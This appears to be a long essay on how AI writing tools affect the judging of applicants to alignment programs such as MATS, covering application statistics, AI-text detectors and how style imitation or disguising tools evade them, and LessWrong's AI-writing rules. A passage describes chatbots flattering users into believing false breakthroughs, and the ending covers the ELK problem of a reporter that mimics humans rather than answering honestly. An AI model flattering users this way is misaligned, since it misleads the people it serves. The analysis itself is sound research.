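Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined 5.8 million applications on the same site from the months around the writing tool's launch. After the launch, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which were which. People who wrote their own letters therefore got less credit for matching them to the job.

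Employers relied more on reputation instead. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores on the site rose by 22%. A similar shift would be bad for newcomers to alignment research, who have no track record. It might not even help mentors choose better, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics account for only about 3% of the variation in freelancers' ability. However, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion after the tool's launch, so the harm may have been small or slow to appear.

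Freelancers' proposals are much less substantial than applications to MATS. Before ChatGPT, they averaged 89 words and took about a minute and a half to write. Employers also paid more for tailoring but not detectably more for clear English and a professional tone, so the lost signal was mostly apparent effort and only partly polish. The equivalent of tailoring in an alignment application would be an answer that engages closely with one mentor's agenda, which a chatbot can also write if the applicant pastes in the mentor's description of the stream.

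### When AI makes applicants easier to judge

AI can also make a written signal more informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) uses a model to show that the effect depends on whether experts or non-experts gain more from AI. Suppose a reader marks pitches out of 10, and experts average 7 and non-experts 5 without AI. If AI adds 1 mark to an expert's pitch and 3 to a non-expert's, both average 8 and the marks no longer separate them. If AI adds 2 marks to an expert's pitch and none to a non-expert's, the gap grows from 2 marks to 4.

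In a 2023 experiment, 343 people wrote cover letters or start-up pitches in one field where they had experience and one where they had none. Each person wrote without ChatGPT first, and could then use it to improve the text. Another 801 people, with experience of hiring or investing, estimated whether each writer knew the field. Their errors grew by 4% to 9% when writers could use ChatGPT, and they were more willing to pay for other evidence, such as a background check.

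For writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, ChatGPT made the estimates more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues had expected that knowledge of the subject might help people with weaker English steer the chatbot, while people who lacked both that knowledge and strong English would struggle.

A chatbot could correct the grammar of the second invented applicant in the section on jargon, who had a serious objection but clumsy English, and a mentor would be more likely to notice the objection. The first applicant's paragraph was already smooth, so the chatbot would add little. AI would improve judging if most people with clumsy prose were like the second applicant, but most clumsy applications probably contain no real idea, and AI improves their prose too.

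The experiment is a limited guide to judging newcomers to alignment, for two reasons. Evaluators knew which pitches were written with ChatGPT's help, while mentors usually don't know this about the writing they judge. The benefit for experts may also have depended on how much steering ChatGPT needed in 2023, and a chatbot that needs less steering probably gives more help to people who know little.

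### Scientific papers

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They estimated from the words in each abstract whether a language model had helped to write it, and counted longer sentences and longer words as more complex writing. For papers posted since 2023, they used publication in a journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough measure of quality.

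More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Promotional language, which Peng and co-authors had linked to success in grant applications, showed the same reversal. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference in 2024 also showed the reversal for complexity.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak work. They may be right, but their data would look much the same if authors in a hurry relied most on AI, or if reviewers recognised the style and marked it down. They acknowledge that they cannot show causation, and their method misses authors who edit AI text heavily. If the prose did disguise weak work, it did not fool reviewers completely, since they gave the more complex AI-assisted papers lower scores. But a mentor reading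 300 words on a question that no experiment can settle lacks the methods and results that reviewers could examine.

AI also seems to give judges more to read. Authors posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the repository, after their first paper with signs of AI. On Freelancer.com, the average job drew more than twice as many applications after ChatGPT's release as before. With less time for each text, readers have more reason to judge by quick impressions, even though these have become less reliable.

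### AI-written answers at MATS

MATS ran its summer 2026 applications through Pangram, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to analyse, 772 (37%) had at least one answer that Pangram rated as almost certainly AI-written. Pangram sometimes flags human writing and sometimes misses AI writing, so the figure is only an estimate of how many applicants used AI.

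Some applicants sent in two writing samples, and Pangram flagged 7% of one and 12% of the other. It flagged about a third of the answers to the Empirical track's own questions, over 40% in Policy and Strategy, and about half in Technical Governance. The last two tracks seem the closest to conceptual work, because they probably depend more on written argument than on code.

Applicants whose text was flagged as AI-written did worse. One widely answered question asked applicants to explain their top three choices. Mentors later ranked 5.1% of the 430 people whose answers Pangram flagged, compared with 9.7% of the 1,546 whose answers it rated as human. That gap is too large to attribute to chance.

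The percentages do not show that mentors recognised AI-written text and marked it down, because they include applicants rejected at the language-model stages. Applicants with flagged answers had lower average scores at those stages (1.47 against 1.69). Those scores depend heavily on experience and technical skill, so the applicants who used AI may have had weaker records.

Comparing only people who reached the mentors is more informative. In the Empirical track, an applicant whom mentors ranked had a lower detector score than one they did not rank 55% of the time. The figure was 57% among all applicants, and it would be 50% if the score were irrelevant. MATS concludes that the earlier stages account for most of the effect, but the difference between 57% and 55% is small and may be chance. Either way, AI-written text was a weak sign that mentors would not want an applicant, and they ranked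 about 22 of the 430 people with flagged answers.

MATS also says that the "current implicit penalty seems to work", but it admits in its analysis that it cannot tell whether anyone was applying a penalty, so there is no way to know whether one worked.

### High marks for AI answers on a test of research taste

Some applicants to Empirical streams also took a test of research taste, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives the results for 393 people, including 24 whom MATS marked as having misused AI.

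| Group | People | Average score | Ranked by mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 26 (47%) |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 49 (28%) |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 19 (21%) |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 6 (12%) |
| Marked as misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 3 (12%) |

The 24 scored about as well as the best honest group and roughly 14 points above the average of everyone else. A mentor could not have told them from the strongest applicants by score alone. If all 24 had blended into the top group, they would have made up 30% of it.

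There are at least two explanations. The test may reward features that a chatbot can easily produce, such as a well-organised list of considerations, even if the judgment behind them is poor. Or the AI answers may have been good, in which case the scores accurately reflected the quality of the text but not the applicant's ability. Someone who knows the field could investigate by judging the reasoning in the 24 answers and the top 55 without knowing which were which.

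The figure of 64.2 may be too high for AI answers in general. MATS does not say how it identified misuse, and if surprisingly good answers were one reason for suspicion, people who used AI and scored badly would have gone unnoticed. Some of the other 369 probably also used AI without being caught.

Mentors ranked only 3 of the 24, the same rate as for people below expectations. The streams were probably reacting to the label, though MATS takes the low rate as a sign that they looked past the scores. The result therefore doesn't show that they could have spotted the AI answers without the label.

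### Do language-model graders favour AI prose?

Flagged applicants at MATS received lower scores, but this does not rule out that its language-model graders favour AI-written text. Those applicants could have had records weak enough to outweigh any advantage from the writing.

In Galdin and Silbert's study, a language model gave proposals from the site's AI writing tool an average of 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. The AI-written proposals referred more closely to the job, so the higher marks were probably not bias. In a small sample, the model disagreed with a human reader no more than two human readers disagreed with each other. A human grader following the same instructions would presumably have given marks just as high, and they would have been just as useless for predicting who would do the job well.

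A grader would be biased if it gave higher marks to an AI-written version of an answer that made exactly the same claims. MATS could check for this without taking up mentors' time by giving its graders the test suggested earlier for mentors, using AI rewrites of several hundred human answers. A grader might favor its own style, so MATS would need to use several models for the rewriting.

An applicant can tune a draft to an AI grader, even an unbiased one, more easily than to a human reader. The applicant can ask a similar model to mark the draft against likely criteria, revise it, and repeat until the mark stops rising. The final score then partly measures how many rounds of revision the applicant was willing to do.

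### People who sincerely believe in a false breakthrough

The applicants whom MATS marked for misusing AI presumably knew what they were doing, but other newcomers do not realise that a chatbot has misled them. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 post by the LessWrong user eggsyntax, describes a growing number of people who wrongly believe they have made an important discovery with a chatbot's help.

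The post lists common signs. The person has talked to the chatbot at length or left its memory switched on, has no peer-reviewed work in the area, and has often combined several fields using new terminology. Words such as "recursive", "emergent" and "coherence" appear a lot. The chatbot may have praised the person's brilliance or told them their doubts show the idea is valid.

It is easy to see how this could happen in alignment research. A newcomer suggests that an AI system will stay honest if it constantly checks its beliefs for coherence. The chatbot calls this original, gives it a name and writes a formal definition. Two weeks later the newcomer has 20 pages and believes that they have solved part of the alignment problem. But nothing in the definition rules out a system whose beliefs are perfectly coherent and which lies about them. (This example is invented.)

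Judges may find this newcomer harder to assess than one who is bluffing. The newcomer is sincerely confident, so shows no awkwardness in an interview, and has plenty to say after weeks of conversation with the chatbot. Because the chatbot did the writing, the newcomer also missed the struggle of putting the idea into words, which might have exposed the problem if Graham and Karnofsky are right.

People who edit AI drafts may keep some of the benefit. Workers sent most of the AI-written letters in Cui and colleagues' data with little or no editing. When a worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about two thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted letters. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so editing may not explain the whole difference.

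eggsyntax recommends showing the idea to a different chatbot with no memory of the conversation and without saying whose idea it is, because chatbots tend to validate work that they think belongs to the user. People should decide in advance how much weight to give its answer. They should then state a specific, testable hypothesis and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.

Conceptual alignment research seldom allows that experiment. The post makes an exception for pure mathematics, where it says people probably need feedback from another source, and the same seems true of conceptual work. One commenter argued that the post's standards were too narrow even for science, and suggested asking whether the person really knows the current state of the field. That question suits conceptual work better. For example, the newcomer with the coherence theory could explain how the theory deals with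 the familiar worry that a system might understand honesty perfectly and not care about it.

Nobody seems to know how common such cases are. The post gives no count, and another commenter wondered whether these people exist. But LessWrong's moderators see enough of them to have a standard rejection label that mentions a "sycophancy trap".

### Persuasive text and accurate claims

AI can also write more persuasively than most people, at least in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, who had prepared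 for about eight hours and included four world champions.

Most of the AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7).

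An application form with a word limit removes much of that advantage. But most newcomers still fall far short of an elite debater writing the same number of words. If the result carried over to written answers, a newcomer who persuades no better than the online workers could use AI to submit an answer as convincing as a debating champion's.

The AI's advantage may not carry over to mentors judging newcomers. The experiments measured changes in ordinary people's opinions about public policy during conversations in which the AI could respond to them. The advantage was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), and mentors know their subject well. Hackenburg and colleagues did not assess whether the AI's arguments were sound.

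An earlier study led by Hackenburg found that the most persuasive models and prompts also produced less accurate claims, so careful readers might catch the errors. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a persuasive chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in Hackenburg's study, with 95.7% of them above the threshold for accuracy. This was only one model, but the result suggests newer systems may persuade people with mostly true statements.

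This makes looking up minor claims less useful for mentors. An AI-written answer may get every detail they check right and still reach a conclusion that its true statements don't support, like the "robust path towards scalable oversight" in the first invented paragraph.

### When the idea comes from the model

AI-written text may still contain ideas. eggsyntax adds in the post that AI's involvement is no reason to dismiss an idea, and in the comments mentions papers in which judges who did not know the source rated language models' ideas as highly as people's or higher. The research-taste results may be another example, if the AI answers deserved their marks. It is harder to establish what current systems can add to conceptual alignment research, because judges have to work out whether an AI's arguments are good, just as they do with a person's.

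Good 2026 models can very probably restate a known argument, identify a missing assumption or list objections. If asked what is wrong with the first invented paragraph, such a model might well produce the second applicant's insight, that a system can represent a goal without pursuing it. It is much less clear whether these models can produce distinctions that are new to the field, but a newcomer's application does not need new distinctions.

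A mentor who ignores polish and reads only for substance can therefore also misjudge applicants. Suppose that, besides the 100 applicants who reached a real idea themselves, another 100 submit a good one that a chatbot gave them (again, invented numbers). A mentor who recognised every real idea would find 200, but half would come from applicants who had not reached them on their own.

This may not be a reason to mark down everyone in the second group, since fellows will have the same chatbots during the program and using them well is a skill. If a chatbot suggests ten objections and two are good, someone choosing one at random picks a good one 20% of the time. If applicants with good judgment do so 80% of the time, they are four times as likely to choose well as someone choosing at random. A good choice is then stronger evidence than polish was before AI. That would stop being true if chatbots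 became good at choosing the best of their own suggestions, because applicants could then leave the choice to them too.

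## Detecting and regulating AI-written submissions

Programs and forums can try to identify AI-written text and then reject it, mark it down or ask authors to label it. MATS ran its applications through the detector Pangram, and LessWrong automatically rejects some posts based on a detector's score. Detectors have become good at recognising some AI wording, but they can't show who had the idea, and the rules that rely on them mostly aren't meant to establish that.

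### How a detector reaches a score

Jabarian and Imas (2025) explain in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that a detector gives each text a score, such as a number from 0 to 1, and that the user chooses a threshold above which texts count as AI-written. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms (human texts flagged as AI) but more misses (AI texts that pass as human).

Detectors calculate the score in different ways. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, GPTZero relies on how surprising the word choices are and how much that surprise varies through the text. Pangram is a neural network trained to tell AI writing from human writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, a 2025 study that used Pangram, describes how it divides a text into segments, estimates the probability that each is AI-written, and gives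 the whole text a score and a label such as "human", "mixed" or "AI".

None of these calculations uses information about where the ideas came from. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) took 4,000 abstracts that scientists had published between 2009 and 2018, and had 23 versions of language models reduce each one to its key points and write it up again. They then trained a detector on each version's rewrites and set it to flag 1% of human abstracts. The typical detector caught 99.9% of the rewrites by the version it had trained on, even though the findings in those rewrites were the scientists' own.

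Detectors trained on one version often failed on another, mainly when the two versions favoured different words. The correlation between the difference in vocabulary and the detection rate was −0.85.

For a newcomer's application, there are four simple cases:

| Who had the idea | Who worded it | Correct verdict from a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Applicant | Human |
| Applicant | Chatbot | AI |
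| Chatbot | Applicant | Human |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | AI |

The verdict depends only on the middle column, but a mentor looking for insight cares more about the first. An applicant who asks a chatbot for an objection and retypes it in their own words will probably pass, while one who spends a week working out an objection and has a chatbot write it up will probably fail.

### How often detectors are right

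Pangram's own *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) claims 99% accuracy. Independent tests support roughly that figure for text a chatbot wrote from a simple instruction.

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews and résumés, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human passages. Texts under 50 words were harder to classify. Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of restaurant reviews of that length, even though the researchers had chosen the best threshold for each kind of text. Application answers of a few hundred words are more like the blog posts, which averaged about 200 words and on which Pangram made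 few errors.

Detectors do worse when users ask a model to imitate a particular writer's style. In June 2026 Epoch AI tested Pangram, which again flagged none of the human passages (495 in this test) and caught all 297 AI passages written from a basic prompt. But when Epoch AI showed the models five passages by a real author and asked them to write in the same style, Pangram missed 10% of the results, and 25% of those in scientific writing. An applicant could do the same with a few of their own old essays.

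New models are a bigger problem. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of the 5,000 human abstracts that Nakajima and Mizuno tested. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that was the newest of the 23 tested. The test was generous, because they counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram called it fully human. Pangram's makers retired that version on 30 September 2026. A newer version, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a period before AI text was common, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). That false-alarm rate is excellent, but we can't infer from it how much of Muse-Glimmer's writing the new version would catch.

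A program can't solve this just by running more detectors. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each model version, the detectors together caught nearly all the AI text but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply, 400 of them submit AI-written text, and the detector wrongly flags 3 of the other 600, or 0.5% (all invented numbers). If it catches 90% of the AI-written text, it flags 363 applications, nearly all correctly. Of the 637 that pass, 40 are AI-written, or about 6%. If those 400 applicants switch to a model whose text the detector catches only 20% of the time, it flags 83 applications, still nearly all correctly, but 320 of the 917 that pass are AI-written, or about 35%. A flag is good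 evidence of AI writing in both cases, but a clean result is much weaker evidence of human writing in the second, and the program can't easily tell which case it is in.

Even good detectors often disagree. In the newspaper study, GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written. False alarms also add up when applicants submit several texts, as *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) points out. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per answer, about 2.5% of honest applicants who submit five answers would have at least one flagged. The same study found that false alarms rise sharply if a "mixed" verdict counts as AI use.

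### Readers who know what to look for

Some people can detect AI-written text as well as the best software. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read 300 English articles, half of them AI-written, and identify the AI-written ones. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for writing was wrong on only 1 of the 300. The detector Pangram was about as good at catching AI text but falsely flagged a few more human-written articles.

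Four other readers, who rarely used language models or didn't use them for writing, read the first 60 articles. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to chance. Even so, their confidence averaged 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the experienced readers.

Experienced readers knew which words chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. Inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. A mentor who made that mistake would suspect newcomers of relying on AI because they used the field's technical terms or wrote in the detached style of academic papers.

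A mentor reading alone would probably do worse than these results suggest. One of the five experienced readers caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none after the researchers had the model disguise its style. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. The majority vote hid these errors, but few programs can assign five readers to each application. The readers were also all native English speakers judging magazine and newspaper articles, and the models tested are now well out of date.

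Experienced readers have one advantage over a score, in that they can give reasons. If a mentor says that an answer ends with an empty promise about "robust oversight", the applicant can respond. The criticism is also about the content, so it would be fair whoever wrote the sentence.

### Writers working in a second language

The best-known evidence against detectors, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023), is now mostly of historical interest. It tested seven detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays by non-native English speakers and 88 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays but wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

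Those 18 essays had unusually low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their wording. People with a limited vocabulary tend to choose common words in common orders, and so do chatbots. A detector that relies on predictability will tend to confuse the two kinds of writing.

Pangram doesn't use perplexity, and it raised very few false alarms in the newer tests, which is encouraging. But Epoch AI's human passages came from well-known writers, and Nakajima and Mizuno's came from papers in a leading journal. Many of those scientists presumably wrote English as a second language, though their abstracts had been peer reviewed and edited. Neither test includes a separate false-alarm rate for second-language writers, so they don't show how often Pangram would flag a rough paragraph like the second invented applicant's in the section on jargon.

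The more serious risk for second-language writers may now be getting flagged for using AI to correct their English. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested this with published abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% of them after a language model had lightly edited them. It flagged 80% of lightly edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49% of the two edited sets, respectively. Software for disguising AI text could reduce detection of wholly AI-written abstracts to almost nothing. People who used AI only for light editing, which many guidelines allow, could therefore be more likely to get caught than people who had AI write the whole abstract and then disguised it.

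This contradicts Jabarian and Imas, who found that Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer AI texts after the disguising tool StealthGPT rewrote them. The two studies used different texts and probably different disguising tools, and both the tools and the detectors change quickly. If I were running a program, I would not rely on either result for long without repeating the test.

### LessWrong's rules in 2025 and 2026

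LessWrong adopted its first detailed rules on AI writing in 2025, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (LLM means large language model). A note at the top bars first-time writers from using any AI text. Established users could use AI as a writing or research assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, the moderators asked for at least one minute of work per 50 words. They also told users not to include anything they had not verified or did not understand, and not to write in the typical style of an AI assistant.

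The moderators later decided that their ban on AI style had worked badly. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, from March 2026, they admitted that it had in practice banned nearly all AI writing. They had enforced it fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on everyone else.

The 2026 policy defines "LLM output" and requires authors to put it in a marked block that names the model:

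| Counts as "LLM output" | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Text that a model wrote entirely | Human text that a model edited lightly |
| Human text that a model edited substantially | Human text that uses facts or arguments found or developed with a model's help |
| A model's text that a human edited | Code |

LessWrong automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its detector, and now does this for established users as well as new ones. The moderators also said they would lower the threshold, but did not give a number. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, lowering Pangram's threshold from 0.9 to 0.1 raised its false alarm rate only from 0 to 0.1%, so the change may matter little for wholly human text. It could matter a lot for human text that a model has lightly edited, which LessWrong allows but which may score high.

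Moderators clarified in the comments that changing a few scattered sentences is light editing, while rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs is not. Authors may adopt a useful term that a chatbot suggested, but not whole phrases.

A newcomer may therefore ask a chatbot for its best objection to a well-known alignment proposal, write it up by hand and post it without a label. But a newcomer who thought of the same objection alone and had a chatbot rewrite the whole text must put it in a labelled block. A first post like that would probably be rejected, since the moderators say they are unlikely to approve a new user's post that consists mostly of such blocks.

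One commenter objected to this because they cared much more about whether a model had supplied the facts and arguments than about whether it had written the words. They suggested that authors flag any facts from a model that they had not checked. Another user replied that relying on such facts was like any other bad research, since people could always trust a poor source. That is a fair answer about accuracy, but it doesn't help a mentor who is reading the post to find out what its author can do.

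### Text as testimony

The 2026 announcement draws on an essay by the LessWrong user TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Readers care about the thinking behind a text as well as the words.
2. Someone who asserts something stakes some reputation on it. Others can ask what they meant, why they believe it and what they are unsure about, and can remember later whether they were right.
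3. As of 2025, no mind of the relevant kind stands behind a language model's text, and nobody can question its author in this way.
4. People should therefore not share such text as if someone had written it.

TsviBT also argues that people shouldn't post AI text if it contains something surprising that they haven't checked. If they have checked it thoroughly, they know enough to write something better themselves, and if it contains nothing surprising, there is little reason to post it.

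The third step is the weakest, and several commenters attacked it. One thought that anyone who had used these models would see that they do some kind of thinking. LessWrong's moderators avoid the dispute by basing their policy on a narrower claim, that someone other than the author produced the words, which is true whether or not the model has a mind. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a sentence, the author may have to admit that they didn't write it and aren't confident about it.

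This argument seems stronger for applications than for forum posts, because a program reads an application mainly to learn about the applicant. TsviBT adds that a clumsy or even incorrect sentence can be valuable if its writer is struggling to express a real idea, since a reader may be able to work out what they meant. AI rewriting can remove signs of that struggle. But if the reasoning behind a text is what matters, the argument applies to borrowed ideas as much as to borrowed wording. LessWrong's rules cover only the wording.

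Another commenter gave a different reason for the policy, saying that writing something yourself is a "proof-of-work" that AI mostly removes. This is weak proof by Spence's standard, because copying out a chatbot's answer is no harder for a person without ideas. Someone who types 40 words a minute can copy a 500-word answer in under 13 minutes. Effort may still be informative if judges can see what it went into, which the employers on Freelancer.com could not do.

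### One label for many kinds of help

Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, objected to the policy in the comments on the announcement. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his past writing, and edits what comes back. He complained that the policy put very different amounts of human work under one label, and that he would take that label as a sign to ignore the text. As he understood the rules, he would have had to label several of his popular posts. He would have preferred a tag that rated AI's contribution on a scale.

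The moderators replied that a scale would defeat the purpose. LessWrong posts often refer to private experience, such as being surprised by a result. If a model made up some of these remarks, readers cannot tell from a "50% AI-written" label which ones to believe. Nanda then suggested that authors could declare that they stood behind a text as if they had written it. A moderator answered that people, including many high-karma users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true, and that new users make the claim every day about poor AI-written posts.

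They also told Nanda that his method was fine, since transcribing and tidying dictated speech counted as light editing and all four of the posts he listed had scored 0.0 on LessWrong's detector. People who post heavily edited text can also ask the moderators for permission to leave out the blocks.

The score of 0.0 is less reassuring than it sounds. Giving a model samples of an author's writing and asking it to match that style is close to what Epoch AI did to make detectors fail. Nanda's posts may have scored low because the words were mostly his, as he says, or partly because the model imitated him well. The moderators could accept his account because they know his work. A newcomer who used the same method and got a high score would have to persuade moderators who had no reason to trust them.

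### Does the source matter if the idea is good?

Other users thought LessWrong should judge a text by its quality, regardless of who or what wrote it. One called the restrictions a prejudice against machines and proposed a separate section for AI-assisted posts. Another said they had always found Jan Kulveit's posts valuable, although he writes with AI and this is noticeable in some sentences. The moderators replied that they had deliberately made the blocks unobtrusive, and that good posts will often include AI text. But readers may be less neutral about AI text than the moderators. One commenter joked that the blocks would show them whom to ignore.

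A commenter on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argued that a 2,000-digit number disproving a famous mathematical conjecture would be just as valuable if the post containing it turned out to be AI-written, since anyone can check the number. In the commenter's other example, a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses would become worthless if it turned out to be AI-written.

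An argument in conceptual alignment research falls in between. Readers can check it by thinking it through, but less reliably than they can check the number, so most also rely partly on trust that the author has thought carefully about it. The objection is therefore reasonable for a field that simply wants good arguments, and becomes more so as the models improve. It has much less force for a program choosing fellows, which needs to know whose argument it is.

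Second-language writers have a separate complaint. The second invented applicant made mistakes in every sentence, so correcting them all would mean changing several sentences in a row, which is more than light editing. The announcement does not mention translation. A newcomer who thinks in Polish and has a chatbot put the result into English would seem to need a block, however original the argument. People who find it hard to write for other reasons are in the same position. In the discussion of the 2025 policy, a user who relied on Claude to turn their thoughts into ordinary prose compared two of their comments under one post. The one written with Claude had 13 upvotes and the one written without it had 1. That is only two comments, but it shows why someone might feel that the rule loses them readers.

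A partial way round this is to ask a model for suggestions and make the changes by hand, as one commenter does, never pasting in the model's text. A moderator agreed that this avoids the main problem and said that LessWrong had built a feature for it, which lets a model comment on a draft. An applicant with weak English could ask for a list of mistakes and correct each one. This takes longer than accepting a rewrite, but the applicant sees every change and can reject those that alter the meaning.

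### Screening and disclosure elsewhere

Academic institutions have tried both of LessWrong's methods. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram in 2026 to screen every submission to its position paper track. Position papers argue for a view instead of reporting new results, and they are about as close as a large conference gets to conceptual alignment research. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, the conference rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without reviewing their arguments. At the false-alarm rates in recent tests, very few of the 178 would be wholly human papers. Tests of light editing suggest that, depending on the detection threshold, some could be papers whose authors wrote their own arguments and had AI correct the English.

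Many journals and conferences instead ask authors to disclose their use of AI. Unlike a detector, a disclosure statement can cover ideas as well as wording, and it lets a second-language writer explain what the AI did. But it depends on honesty, and Nakajima and Mizuno cite estimates suggesting AI use has spread faster than disclosure.

Suppose a mentor in a competitive program takes one mark off any answer whose author admits to using AI, and a detector catches only some of those who don't admit it. Applicants who admit it lose a mark for certain, while those who deny it lose one only if they are caught. Someone who admits using AI to fix articles and prepositions is therefore more likely to lose a mark than someone who used a new model to write the whole answer and denies it. A program could avoid this by promising not to mark down disclosed help with language, and by asking only which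 arguments came from a model. It would still need some way to check the answers, such as interviewing applicants about their arguments.

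## Ways of judging the ideas apart from the prose

Detectors and disclosure rules deal mostly with who worded a text. A mentor also needs to know whether the text contains a good idea and whether the applicant could have come up with it. The mentor can ask for a restatement, attack the argument, judge the idea with the original prose hidden, question the applicant, or watch the applicant work for several weeks. Testing the applicant usually takes longer than testing the text.

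### Doing without the key terms

In the party game Taboo, a player has to get a partner to guess a word such as "baseball" without saying obvious clues like "bat" or "pitch". In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Yudkowsky recommends the same restriction for arguments. For example, Albert says that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. If neither may use the word "sound", Albert says that the tree makes the air vibrate, Barry says that nobody hears it, and they turn out not to disagree.

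A shared word can also hide a disagreement. Yudkowsky guesses that if a group of futurists were asked whether AI would arrive within thirty years, at least half would say yes. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using the term, they might describe quite different things. Similarly, a mentor may use "deception" to mean behaving well only during tests, while an applicant uses it to mean any false statement. The mentor then credits the applicant with the mentor's own, more interesting idea.

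Suppose an applicant writes, "Myopic optimisation removes the instrumental incentive for deception." (A myopic system pursues only immediate results.) The mentor asks for the claim without "myopic", "incentive" or "deception", along with a concrete case and an observation that would prove it wrong. Here are two invented replies:

| | Weak reply | Strong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A short-sighted system has no motive to mislead people. | If training scores each answer separately, a system gains nothing by lying now in order to benefit later. |
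| Case | A future AI assistant | A system that reviews code every day and could hide a bug today to make tomorrow's job easier |
| What would refute it | The system turns out to be misleading. | The system accepts a lower score today for a lie that only pays off tomorrow. |

The weak reply swaps each banned word for a synonym, which Yudkowsky warns against. He tells people to describe what an observer would see and what goes on inside, without inventing a new label. The strong reply does this and exposes a gap that the word "deception" had made hard to see. The argument covers only lies that benefit the system later, so a system could still lie to get a better score today, for example by telling the scorer what they want to hear.

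Asking an applicant for a written restatement catches texts that seem to contain more than they do. It might take the applicant 15 minutes and add two or three minutes to the mentor's reading. But a chatbot could produce a strong restatement in seconds, so the exercise reveals little about the author.

The method can also be unfair to good ideas. Most people can't explain "red" to someone who has never seen a colour, but they aren't confused about what red is. An applicant who struggles to restate "agency" may likewise have a real idea that is hard to put into other words, so a failed restatement is a reason to ask again rather than reject the claim. It makes sense to ban only the terms the argument depends on, since replacing a word like "probability" with its definition would make most arguments longer without making them clearer.

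### Trying to break the proposal

A mentor can learn more by looking for a situation in which the applicant's idea fails. The Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, used this method in a public contest in early 2022. The contest was based on a problem described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021).

In the standard example, an AI called the predictor forecasts what a camera will show in a room that contains a diamond. A thief might take the diamond and cover the camera with a screen that shows it still in place. The predictor may have inferred the theft, but its forecast of the video would still show the diamond. Researchers therefore want to train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

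The reporter could learn to translate the information in the predictor, or it could learn to give the answers a person watching the video would give. Both strategies give the same answers whenever people judge the situation correctly. When the video is misleading, only the first gives honest answers. Entrants had to propose a way to train the reporter to give honest answers.

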